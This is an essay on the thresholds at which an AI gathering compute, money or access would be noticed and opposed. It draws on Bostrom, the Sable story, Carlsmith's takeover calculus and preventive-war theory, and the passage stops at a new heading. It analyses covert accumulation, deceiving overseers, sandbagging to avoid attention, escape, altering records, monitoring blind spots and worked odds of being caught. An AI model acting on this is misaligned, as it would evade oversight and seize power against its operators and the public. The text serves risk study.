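# How much an AI could accumulate before provoking strategic opposition

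## The question and the three thresholds it involves

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own. It runs software, rents computers and sometimes spends money. Researchers who study how people might lose control of such systems worry about accumulation, in which an AI system gathers money, computing power or access beyond what its task needs or its operators intended. With enough of these, an agent might become impossible to stop. But people tend to notice when something they are responsible for keeps growing, and eventually they act. How much could an AI accumulate before that happens, and would it ever be enough to matter?

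Suppose a retailer puts an agent in charge of its stock forecasts. In the first week the agent rents ten processors, spends $500 and can read one sales database. Each week after that, it rents about 10% more processors and its bill rises in proportion. It occasionally asks to read another database or to start a job without waiting for approval. It gives a reason each time, and the forecasts do improve. After fifteen weeks the agent rents about forty processors for about $2,000 a week. After a year it would have about 1,400 processors and a weekly bill of $71,000, and somebody would surely have noticed by then. The harder questions are who would notice first, whether that person would mind, and whether anyone who minded could do much about it.

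### Why an agent would gather resources at all

The standard answer goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. He called this tendency a "drive" because it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, is a robot that only wants to play chess. That goal doesn't include acquiring money or computers, but more matter, energy and time would help the robot with its chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

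Computing power is the most basic resource for today's agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, compares it to food, except that an agent with more computing power can run more copies of itself, take more reasoning steps, and hold more in memory.

An agent may not pursue resources even if they would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents reach many different goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it, and objects that writers often treat the first as if it established the second. The objection seems right. More money would help most people do most of what they want, but few steal to get it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that whether extra resources become valuable to a system depends on the system and its constraints.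 The question about thresholds is therefore how far an agent would get if it did accumulate resources.

### Noticing, opposing and having enough

The salience threshold is the amount of accumulation at which some observer notices it and thinks it worth attention. For the retailer, this might be forty processors, when an accountant queries the bill. The opposition threshold is the amount, or speed, of accumulation at which someone able to stop it tries to. This might be a hundred processors, when the weekly bill passes $5,000 and the finance director refuses to sign. Between the two thresholds, the accountant may well ask about the bill, get a sensible reply and pay it.

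Even under close supervision, people can notice a problem well before they stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company shut the run down two and a half hours after that.

The sufficiency level is the amount an AI must accumulate before nobody can stop it, or before it can reach its goal despite resistance. This level depends heavily on the goal. An agent that only has to keep running for another month needs far less than one that has to govern a country. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals even if they act together. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such a lead is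 relative to its time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Nobody knows where this level lies. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this far too demanding, since controlling a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. By contrast, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and he expected that others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it steal theirs.

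Christiano also described a case in which the sufficiency level drops to what a company already has. If AI research capacity suddenly became the resource that counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% without acquiring anything new.

An example with invented numbers shows how the thresholds interact. The salience threshold is still 40 processors and the opposition threshold is still 100, but the retailer now needs some weeks to disconnect the agent after deciding to, because the warehouse depends on its forecasts. A real takeover would not depend on a few hundred processors, but the same structure would apply.

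| Weekly growth | Sufficiency level | Time needed to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 processors | 4 weeks | The agent has enough in week 19; nobody opposes it until week 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 processors | 4 weeks | Opposition begins in week 25; the agent loses everything in week 29, with about 160 processors |
| 100% | 1,000 processors | 4 weeks | Opposition begins in week 4; the agent has enough in week 7, a week before the response takes effect |
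| 100% | 1,000 processors | 1 week | Opposition begins in week 4; the agent loses everything in week 5, with 320 processors |

With a sufficiency level of 60, the agent wins without ever meeting resistance. The accountant has known about the growth since week 15, and it makes no difference. This is the situation that Bostrom's story of an AI preparing in secret needs. With a sufficiency level of 1,000, quiet growth is not enough, and the agent has to cross the gap between 100 and 1,000 before the response lands. For steady growth the crossing time in weeks is

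ln(sufficiency level ÷ opposition threshold) ÷ ln(1 + weekly growth rate)

and the agent gets across only if this is shorter than the response time. A tenfold gap and a four-week response call for growth of at least 78% a week.

An agent growing that fast would probably meet opposition at a smaller amount, because a bill that doubles every week looks much worse than one that rises slowly. Opponents may also act early because of what they expect the agent to become, as bargaining models of war predict for rising states. If people can respond within hours, as OpenAI did, an agent would need a sudden jump to cross a tenfold gap, such as a single permission that opens a whole system.

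*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each of these gets in the way of the others. Going slowly has a drawback because other AI projects keep growing in the meantime, which raises the amount needed to beat them.

### Money, computing power and access have different observers

So far the example has had one accountant and one director. Real accumulation leaves traces in several places, and different people look at each.

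*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts to list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. Money shows up in billing anomalies, procurement records and budget allocations. These are mostly easy to obtain, but the people who know how to read them do not currently think of them as evidence about AI. Computing power is visible mainly to cloud providers. The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring there, because the most capable models run through a small number of providers. Yet the companies that can see this activity are not the ones monitoring for AI safety risks, so a provider that notices a customer growing 10% a week may simply welcome the business.

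A short exchange under *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* illustrates the same distinction, since a training run can be hidden from the public but visible to the supplier. One reader remarked that secrecy cannot be that hard, because several AI companies carry out large training runs that outsiders know nothing about. Another replied that whoever supplies the data centre presumably knows who is buying.

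Access is different again, because a new permission need not produce a bill. The person who sees it is the one who grants it, and that person's attention declines over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI assistants, 70.1% of survey participants reported paying close attention to permissions. But participants tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. One interviewee recalled being quite worried at first, until the requests started to look alike. These are self-reports, and actual attention may well be lower.

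AI companies mostly use software to monitor their agents. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a human safety reviewer. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. A monitor may therefore detect something at a very low level of accumulation without the people who have authority to act finding out.

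An agent therefore faces many salience thresholds at once, one for each observer. The lowest matters only if that observer can intervene or will tell somebody who can. Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines the financial, technical and organisational traces for this purpose. A large accumulation can look small to each person who sees only part of it.

### Written limits and human suspicion

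Thresholds also differ in who sets them and how. A published line, such as the retailer's $5,000 signature rule, is a numerical limit written into a rule, above which somebody must report or approve something. Anyone who has read the rule knows the limit and can stay below it with little more than arithmetic and an understanding of what the rule counts.

Judged suspicion is an observer's decision that a pattern looks wrong, without reference to a fixed number. The experts in *Signals in the Noise* most consistently endorsed signals of this kind, such as doing far more than a task requires or bringing great sophistication to a trivial objective. These judgments depend on context, so forty processors that would go unremarked at a film studio would prompt a phone call at a bakery.

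The threshold for suspicion also changes over time, while a rule stays fixed until someone amends it. Bollinger and colleagues report that human oversight weakens as agents prove useful, which raises the threshold for the agents that have been around longest. A frightening news story could lower it again overnight.

Many real controls mix the two. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for humans, such as approving large training runs or shutting agents down. Such a list is public and definite, like a published line, but it specifies types of decisions rather than amounts. A person still has to judge each case, and may just approve whatever the agent proposes.

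To deliberately stay below the threshold of judged suspicion, an agent needs observer modelling, which means predicting what a particular person, monitor or auditor can see, what they will infer and how they will respond. An agent could also stay below the threshold by luck or because nobody is looking.

### Does quiet accumulation take strategic skill?

On one view, an agent that picks up useful options as it goes along may accumulate a great deal without planning to gain power or considering who is watching. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding. The hiders nonetheless learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barriers. Control of the blocks was a by-product of playing well. The seekers responded by learning to use ramps to get past the barriers.

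*Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, by the researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), defends a strong form of this view. Humans drove the Hawaii chaff flower extinct by building things near it, and probably gave the plant hardly a thought. A powerful AI might treat humans the same way, and then an overseer searching its reasoning for a plot would find none. Wentworth considers the objection that people would resist, and answers that they probably would not do so in any way that mattered. He thinks people mostly watch symbols of status, such as who is president, and do not track the low-level outcomes that an AI would want to control.

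The opposing view starts from the fact that other people want the same resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power is at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. Replying to Wentworth, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that humans will try to notice an AI grabbing power, and that the most obvious reason they would fail is that the AI is working to hide it, which requires the AI to think about what they will notice.

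Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the argument in terms of the plans open to an AI. The easiest way to get more resources is usually to ask for them. But while the AI runs on computers that humans oversee and can turn off, asking may expose it, so it has to choose a more laborious plan. The only reason Shah could see for doing so was something like an expectation that humans would otherwise notice and shut it down. He thought this held even for very intelligent systems, because it depends on which plans are available.

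Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's claim in the case of an AI loose on the internet, running on computers that nobody oversees. He also allowed that training might give an AI such good habits that it never thinks of plans that would expose it, though something in training would have to select for those habits. Whether such a habit counts as strategic skill is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters in practice because someone reading the AI's reasoning might catch a deliberate plan to avoid notice and would find no trace of a habit.

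An agent's behavior can be evidence of whether it is modelling its overseers. It probably is if it passes up an easy, open route to more resources for a roundabout one they are less likely to see. An agent that takes the open route and keeps what it gains because nobody checks doesn't need to model them.

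## Hidden growth in argument and fiction: Bostrom's preparation phase and the Sable scenario

The best-known account of an AI that grows while fooling its overseers is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the online reading group on the book, summarises the takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can help to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises explosively. In the third phase, covert preparation, it works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that nobody can resist.

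### What the hidden phase assumes

By the time Bostrom's AI starts hiding, it has already been through the intelligence explosion. It may have all six of what he calls superpowers: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. By a superpower, Bostrom means an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that good at hacking or making money would have little need to stockpile resources in advance, because it could take what it wanted when it was ready. During the preparation phase it mostly has to hide how capable it is and what it wants, so someone monitoring its spending might notice nothing unusual.

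Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and behaves better as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it strikes without warning. The reference entry *Treacherous Turn* describes this as a threshold of capability, which is the sufficiency level measured in ability instead of money or processors. The agent has a reason to seem friendly only below the threshold, where operators can still shut it down or change its goals.

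The deception need not last long. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It sincerely gives helpful answers and earns money until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Only then does it have a plan to hide, and if it is already strong enough, it doesn't need to hide it.

To sustain a long hidden phase, an AI has to care enough about the distant future to wait for it, know what its overseers find reassuring, and judge correctly when it can safely stop pretending. Bostrom's story also depends on overseers who treat good behaviour as evidence of good intentions, cannot read the AI's reasoning well enough to check, and have no comparably capable system helping them.

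People disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to keep up the act. *Treacherous Turn* cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. If so, a deceptive AI would probably give itself away while still weak.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks the difficulty of hiding its aims depends on what the AI does in the meantime. An AI that only waits can act like any well-behaved system until it has an obvious chance to escape, so it has few lies to keep track of. One that starts undermining its overseers early has to explain its actions to them and get through audits and security reviews. Secretly gathering resources has the same drawback, because a growing collection of processors is harder to hide than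 an intention.

But an AI that waits, doing all its work properly in the meantime, may help people build defences against it. Carlsmith also allows that deception gets easy when the deceiver is far more sophisticated than everyone else, like an adult playing the bluffing game Werewolf with children. He suspects that people who expect scheming to be easy often have such a gap in mind.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital agent could plan over periods that people barely consider, because it doesn't age. Waiting that long would suit an AI that had no competitors. But other developers are building more capable systems every few months, and one of those systems would probably overtake an AI that waited for decades.

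### Could one system outgrow the world unseen?

The economist Robin Hanson has long objected to the idea that, before any hiding, a single system would get far ahead of everyone else. He argued about it with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, on the blog they then shared, and again in a public debate in 2011. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of it as a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around.

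Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his picture of many people inventing things over decades and building on each other's inventions, with no single moment when the world changed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that most progress consists of many small improvements with an occasional bigger one. Citations to academic papers show the same pattern in every field. If AI is like this, no project can get far ahead without a long run of visible advances, so the world will have plenty of warning. When *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson complained that Bostrom hardly mentioned the problem in 300 pages.

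Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But his argument about warning doesn't depend on that forecast, because progress can be quick and still be spread across many companies.

How useful a warning is depends on speed, as it did with the retailer's agent. An AI that becomes conspicuous at $1 billion needs about ten more doublings to reach $1 trillion, roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year. People would have ten years to react if its money doubled every year, which would be extremely fast for any company, but only ten days if it doubled every day. There would be time to organise some opposition in Hanson's scenario, but probably not in Yudkowsky's.

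*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's use of trends. Hanson expects AI to fit a historical pattern in which the world economy has passed through a few long phases of growth. The paper argues that someone predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity would calculate the effects of that much energy, and wouldn't get far by extending a curve. This objection is fair, but the physics of a bomb is well understood, and nobody has an equally good account of how fast an AI could improve itself. The reply therefore weakens Hanson's case but adds little support for Yudkowsky's.

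A better reply is that the AI doesn't have to outgrow the economy, because it can use the existing one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training a new human takes decades, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They therefore expect that once AIs are smart enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will soon be running. An AI can likewise use existing factories and laboratories until it has built better ones. In this version there may be no unusual growth to notice, since the company and its customers have already paid for the hardware.

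This still assumes that enough intelligence turns existing equipment into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like an elephant's to a mouse. Size alone doesn't determine who wins, and small forces have beaten large states, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas.

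Hanson's warning signs also matter only if someone sees them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI company could keep a burst of rapid AI progress secret, even without government involvement, and might have good reasons to. Outsiders would then have no part in the decisions that followed. Because the company would be keeping the secret, an AI inside it could grow enormously without the public finding out, and without having to hide from the public itself.

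### Sable: a hidden rise, stage by stage

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of their book to a story about Sable, an AI made by a company called Galvanic. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose to make the events slow and comprehensible. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and gone straight to superintelligence.

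The slower version is more useful here because Sable has to gather resources while it is still fairly limited. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable tries to improve itself early on but finds that it has its own alignment problem, because further training would change its goals and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Sable therefore has to prepare in secret before it becomes superintelligent, whereas Bostrom's AI does so afterward.

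| Stage | What Sable holds | Who could notice | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | 200,000 GPUs (the specialised processors that run AI) for 16 hours | Galvanic's engineers and automated monitors | The monitors miss a change in its thinking, and the engineers like the results |
| Commercial release, days later | Access to corporate customers' networks | Galvanic and the customers | It looks like an ordinary product |
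| Escape | A copy of itself outside Galvanic, and 2,000 GPUs | Galvanic's security staff, and whoever lost the money or hardware | Sable has several ways out and needs only one |
| The next two months | A public model of its own design, income, human helpers, some robots | Galvanic, and a great many people who each deal with one copy | Sable alters Galvanic's records, and each person sees very little |
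| Another three months | The ability to sabotage rival AI companies | The rivals | The damage looks like bad luck and scandal |
| Plague and aftermath | Nearly every GPU in the world, then a robot workforce | Everyone | People need the AI to find cures |

During the overnight test, Galvanic asks Sable to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel thought-processes to them and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its methods of thinking. The book compares Sable to 200,000 brains sharing memories. If that means one thought-process per GPU, less than 7% of the hardware is doing the assigned work. The engineers don't notice because they check the answers in the morning but not how the processors were used overnight.

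The automated monitors fail for another reason. Galvanic tested them on earlier models, and Sable's thinking drifts so far from what those models did that no alarm goes off. Sable isn't yet trying to evade the monitors, so their failure doesn't depend on careless observers or on Sable understanding how it is being watched.

A little later that night, Sable begins to model its observers. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because the proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", according to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No rule at Galvanic limits how much mathematics an AI may do, so Sable has to guess which results would please the engineers and which would alarm them. It settles on solving a few modest problems.

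Sable also predicts that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, and it makes sure that this training reinforces its plan. This requires predicting a company procedure, which is much easier than predicting a person's suspicion.

Sable doesn't have to scheme for its next gain, because Galvanic releases it to corporate customers, who install it on their own networks. Sable then gets a copy of itself out of Galvanic and illegally obtains 2,000 GPUs. That is only 1% of the number it had overnight, but nobody is monitoring them.

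The story explains less at this stage than at any other. It offers several ways Sable might have escaped and found hardware, and relies more on the number of options than on any mistake by the guards. Bollinger and colleagues use a similar plot turn in their own hypothetical, in which an agent inside an AI company's research systems realises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Researchers notice that it is consuming unusual resources, but when they try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere.

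Over the following two months, Sable relies on both prediction and inattention. It replaces Galvanic's next public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design and alters records to cover this up, which requires predicting where Galvanic's staff would look. Staying hidden gets easier once the model is released. Copies of it befriend lonely people, take freelance work, influence lobbyists and arrange access to biology laboratories. Each copy has to convince the person it deals with, but someone who hires one freelancer has no reason to wonder what the other copies are doing, so no one notices the operation as a whole.

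After about five months, Sable has sabotaged competing companies but cannot reach some military laboratories, one of which might build something that could challenge it. Quiet growth has not been enough, so Sable designs a virus. An outbreak follows, and a human researcher takes the blame. This stage depends on luck as well as planning, including a distracted security monitor and badly timed bagpipe-playing by the neighbours, although an AI dared the neighbours to play.

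Sable then makes by far its largest gain, and it does so in public. The virus causes cancers, and each patient needs a personalised cure, which Sable-mini can propose after an hour's work on their genome. People therefore devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini. Once a tenth of the population has died, nobody resists handing jobs to machines either. Sable has gone from 2,000 stolen processors to nearly all the world's GPUs without having to hide the increase, though it still has to hide its goal.

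### What the authors and their critics say about the observers

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they put Galvanic at the more paranoid end of the realistic range to give Sable a challenge. They think actual companies take only as much care as they can manage without slowing down, and that the most reckless company matters more than the most responsible one. For readers who find Galvanic too careless, the same companion site explains that it is careless partly because that's realistic.

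The critiques of the book listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. "Unfalsifiable" is a somewhat fair description of the Sable scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story's details as illustrations and only its ending as a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing the chess program Stockfish, who can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that Sable follows one of many routes to the same outcome. Showing that a particular stage wouldn't work therefore doesn't refute any claim they are committed to.

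The argument that an AI has many routes to resources is weaker than it looks, because how much it could gather unnoticed depends heavily on the details. Suppose Sable has ten ways to obtain hardware, each with an even chance of failing. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on the same security team failing to notice, it is closer to one in two. A failed attempt may also alert the team, which makes the other nine harder. The chess comparison has a similar weakness, because both players can see the whole board and Stockfish doesn't lose if its opponent works out its plan.

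AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and changed some of Sable's abilities. In the book, Sable reasons in strings of numbers and thinks as one mind across all its hardware. Today's leading models do neither, so the video has Sable reason in text and run as many separate copies. The producers say they wanted to show that no breakthrough is necessary, and that they weren't criticizing the book's realism. But the change to text affects the first stage, because a monitor can read it. The video's Sable is less hidden by default than the original and has to be more careful about what it writes.

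### When getting caught matters

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable AI could easily take over by any of many routes. Carlsmith's 2024 framework shows how much depends on whether they are right.

He starts with the conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over. It must be good at planning, act on its plans, and consider takeover among its options. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Slow, hidden growth requires an even longer horizon, since the AI has to care about results months or years away.

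Then the AI has to weigh its incentives. In a simplified form, it prefers to attempt a takeover if

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

where p is its chance of success, S is how much it values succeeding, F is how much it values the result of a failed attempt, I is its reluctance to do what the attempt requires, such as lying, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. If p is close to 1, the term for failure almost vanishes, and the AI hardly needs to care what happens if someone catches it. Having many routes also shrinks I, because an AI that dislikes lying can pick a route without much lying in it. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, in Bostrom and Yudkowsky among others, leans heavily on both.

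If takeover is difficult, an AI's reasons against attempting it can affect its decision. An AI that values success at 100, failure at 0 and its peaceful alternative at 60, and subtracts 5 for its reluctance to attempt takeover, should try only if its chance of success is above 65%. Developers could discourage it by making the peaceful alternative more attractive or by instilling a stronger dislike of deception, even if they did so imprecisely.

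Carlsmith says the same reasoning applies to more modest power-seeking, which would include accumulating resources. Suppose each extra batch of processors is worth 2 points to an agent, and each attempt to take one carries a 3% chance of getting caught. If the agent is caught, it loses 50 points plus everything it has gathered. The first batch is worth taking because the expected gain is 1.94 points and the expected loss is 1.5. But the agent has more to lose after every success. By the ninth batch, the expected loss is 1.98 points, which exceeds the expected gain, so an agent that considers one batch at a time should stop at eight.

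If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the same agent should take 74 batches. A small difference in how closely people are watching produces a ninefold difference in how much the agent gathers, so the agent needs a good estimate of the risk. An agent that believes the risk is 1% when it is 3% will continue far past the point where it should stop, and real agents make mistakes about who is watching them.

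It might go further if the next batch would take it past the sufficiency level, because a much larger risk could then be worthwhile. An agent that expects to lose everything anyway also has little reason to hold back, since it would gain little from a peaceful alternative. The agent in Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical is in this position, because its developers may be about to change it or shut it down.

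### Growth in plain sight

People willingly give Sable most of its hardware. In another family of scenarios, people willingly supply AI systems from the beginning, without a plague to prompt them. *What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one such scenario. People let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems do well on things that are easy to measure, such as profit. The world becomes harder to understand, and people gradually lose the ability to change its course.

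In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI could run in a similar scenario. He assumes that an AI able to do roughly any remote job arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

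Companies would create the copies because they were profitable, and everyone would know about them. Over time AI systems would take on high-level decisions in business and perhaps operate military equipment. Karnofsky expects a few incidents of AIs causing trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using them. In this scenario, AI has long since passed the salience threshold, and the opposition threshold rises as people come to depend on the systems.

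Yudkowsky and Soares accept that things could go this way. One of the alternatives in *Why did you pick this setup?* involves no breakthrough. AI gradually spreads through the economy, often pursuing ends that nobody quite intended, and people patch the problems as they arise. Things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could push humans aside.

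Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, has argued that such growth could stay peaceful. AIs that sold their labour on an open market might become far richer than people and would have little reason to attack them. AIs would also benefit from secure property. Societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder when their own turn was coming. Older AIs would similarly worry that newer ones might take their property. Barnett doesn't regard a peaceful outcome like this as especially bad, so on his view there may be nothing people ought to oppose.

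Some of Barnett's critics doubt that AIs would get so rich, because anyone could train another AI to undercut them. Others doubt that the law would keep protecting property, because an AI might obey it only while disobedience was risky, and from outside this would look the same as sincere respect for property. They also note that, historically, weaker groups holding valuable resources have often fared badly. Barnett's argument seems strongest while many AIs with different aims keep one another in check, and it is much weaker if they can act together.

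Even lawful growth would provoke opposition at some point. Members of the reading group in *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that only trades shares. One worried that it might collect trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another thought the world would permanently close the stock markets rather than let one actor become so dominant, and that people would go back to signing paper on a trading floor. This may overstate how decisive governments are, but they do break up monopolies, even when they don't suspect a plot. An AI that kept growing through honest trade would eventually have to predict how much dominance people would tolerate.

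Several companies using many AIs might never trigger that reaction, because no single owner looks too large. Then nobody has to hide how much the AIs control, and growth requires almost no modelling of observers. Hostile AIs would still have to conceal their intentions. Karnofsky notes that most of the servers would be in a few areas, which people could attack or shut down if those intentions became obvious. By Carlsmith's reasoning, this concealment takes little effort, since the AIs can mostly just do their jobs. But they have to judge when they are strong enough to stop pretending, and they may get only one attempt.

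Karnofsky suggests a way to make even that test easier to pass. AIs might openly run their own headquarters, with human allies and enough weapons to inflict serious losses on an attacker. People could see that the AIs wanted autonomy and were gathering resources without knowing how serious the threat was. They might hesitate to attack, as they do with a small but well-armed country.

AIs with no hostile aim have nothing to hide and no need to choose when to strike. Even without predicting how people would react, they could pass the point after which people can no longer take back control, and quite possibly they wouldn't know they had passed it.

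## Rising states and the rivals who did or did not oppose them

People have far more experience with growing states than with growing AIs, and international relations has the most developed theory of when growing power provokes opposition. The historian A.J.P. Taylor argued that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, which a state begins to fight a rival before the rival gets stronger. Writers on AI have borrowed the theory to ask when people would act against an AI whose power was growing relative to theirs.

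### Why a weakening state attacks

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by estimating who would win and dividing things accordingly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't, even when they agree about each other's strength and motives. A state that will be stronger next year cannot bind itself to honour this year's deal, and no higher authority can force it to. Its rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's it would have had a great deal of bargaining power.

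Suppose two states share a territory worth 100 a year. Whoever wins a war keeps all of it, but the damage costs each side 5 a year. The rising state now has a 30% chance of winning. By fighting, it can expect 25 a year (30 minus 5), and its declining rival can expect 65 (70 minus 5). Any peaceful split that gives the rising state between 25 and 35 is better than war for both.

Now suppose everyone knows that the riser's chance will jump to 70% next year. From then on it could get 65 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and the decliner will have at most 35. But the decliner can still get 65 a year by attacking now. Even if the riser offered the entire 100 this year, that wouldn't make up for losing 30 in every later year, so the decliner attacks.

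Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a general condition. It applies when the discount factor is close to one, meaning that both states value next year's benefits almost as highly as this year's. The decliner is then sure to fight if

rise in the riser's chance of winning in one step × value of the prize > combined costs of fighting

A jump of 40 percentage points exceeds the limit of 10 points, but a jump of 4 does not. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a slightly different version, in which fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a tenth, the limit is about 11 points.

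Ten steps of 4 would leave the decliner just as weak in the end, but none of them meets the condition. The condition identifies only cases where war is certain, so failing to meet it doesn't guarantee peace. Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. The outcome depends on how much the decliner cares about later years.

| How the riser gains 40 points | Decliner's return from fighting at once | Best peaceful deal if each year counts 10% less than the last | Best peaceful deal if each year counts 1% less than the last |
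|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 40 | 65 | 42 | 36 |
| Ten steps of 4 | 65 | 73 | 41 |

These figures are yearly averages, weighted by how much each year counts. At a 10% discount rate, the decliner tolerates ten small steps but fights over a single large one. It tolerates the small steps because the heaviest losses are a decade away, when they count for about a third as much as losses today, and because the riser will meanwhile settle for a small share, expecting a bigger one later. At 1%, the decliner fights in both cases, and it starts to tolerate the small steps at about 6%. A minister facing an election probably behaves more like the decliner at 10%.

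An AI's whole rise might take ten weeks, and nobody discounts the future much over so short a period. An overseer who could see where the growth was heading ought therefore to oppose it at the start, however small the steps. An AI could grow in small steps without opposition only if its overseers compared each week's bill with the previous week's and never projected the trend forward.

In this theory, strength alone does not provoke war. If the rising state already has a 70% chance of winning and that chance stays the same, both states can accept any split that gives it between 65% and 75% of what is in dispute. The danger comes from how much its power is expected to grow, and how fast. Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth shifts military power fast enough to explain wars in this way, although realistic numbers are hard to find for such a simple model.

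The available means of attack also matter. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) examined twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and argued that the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state planned a campaign of manoeuvre, while a state that planned a war of attrition accepted the shift without fighting. Twelve cases can't settle much, but the same reasoning applies to AI. An overseer who can stop an agent by revoking a password will do so on much weaker grounds than one who would first have to rebuild a warehouse system.

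### Growing by asking for a little more

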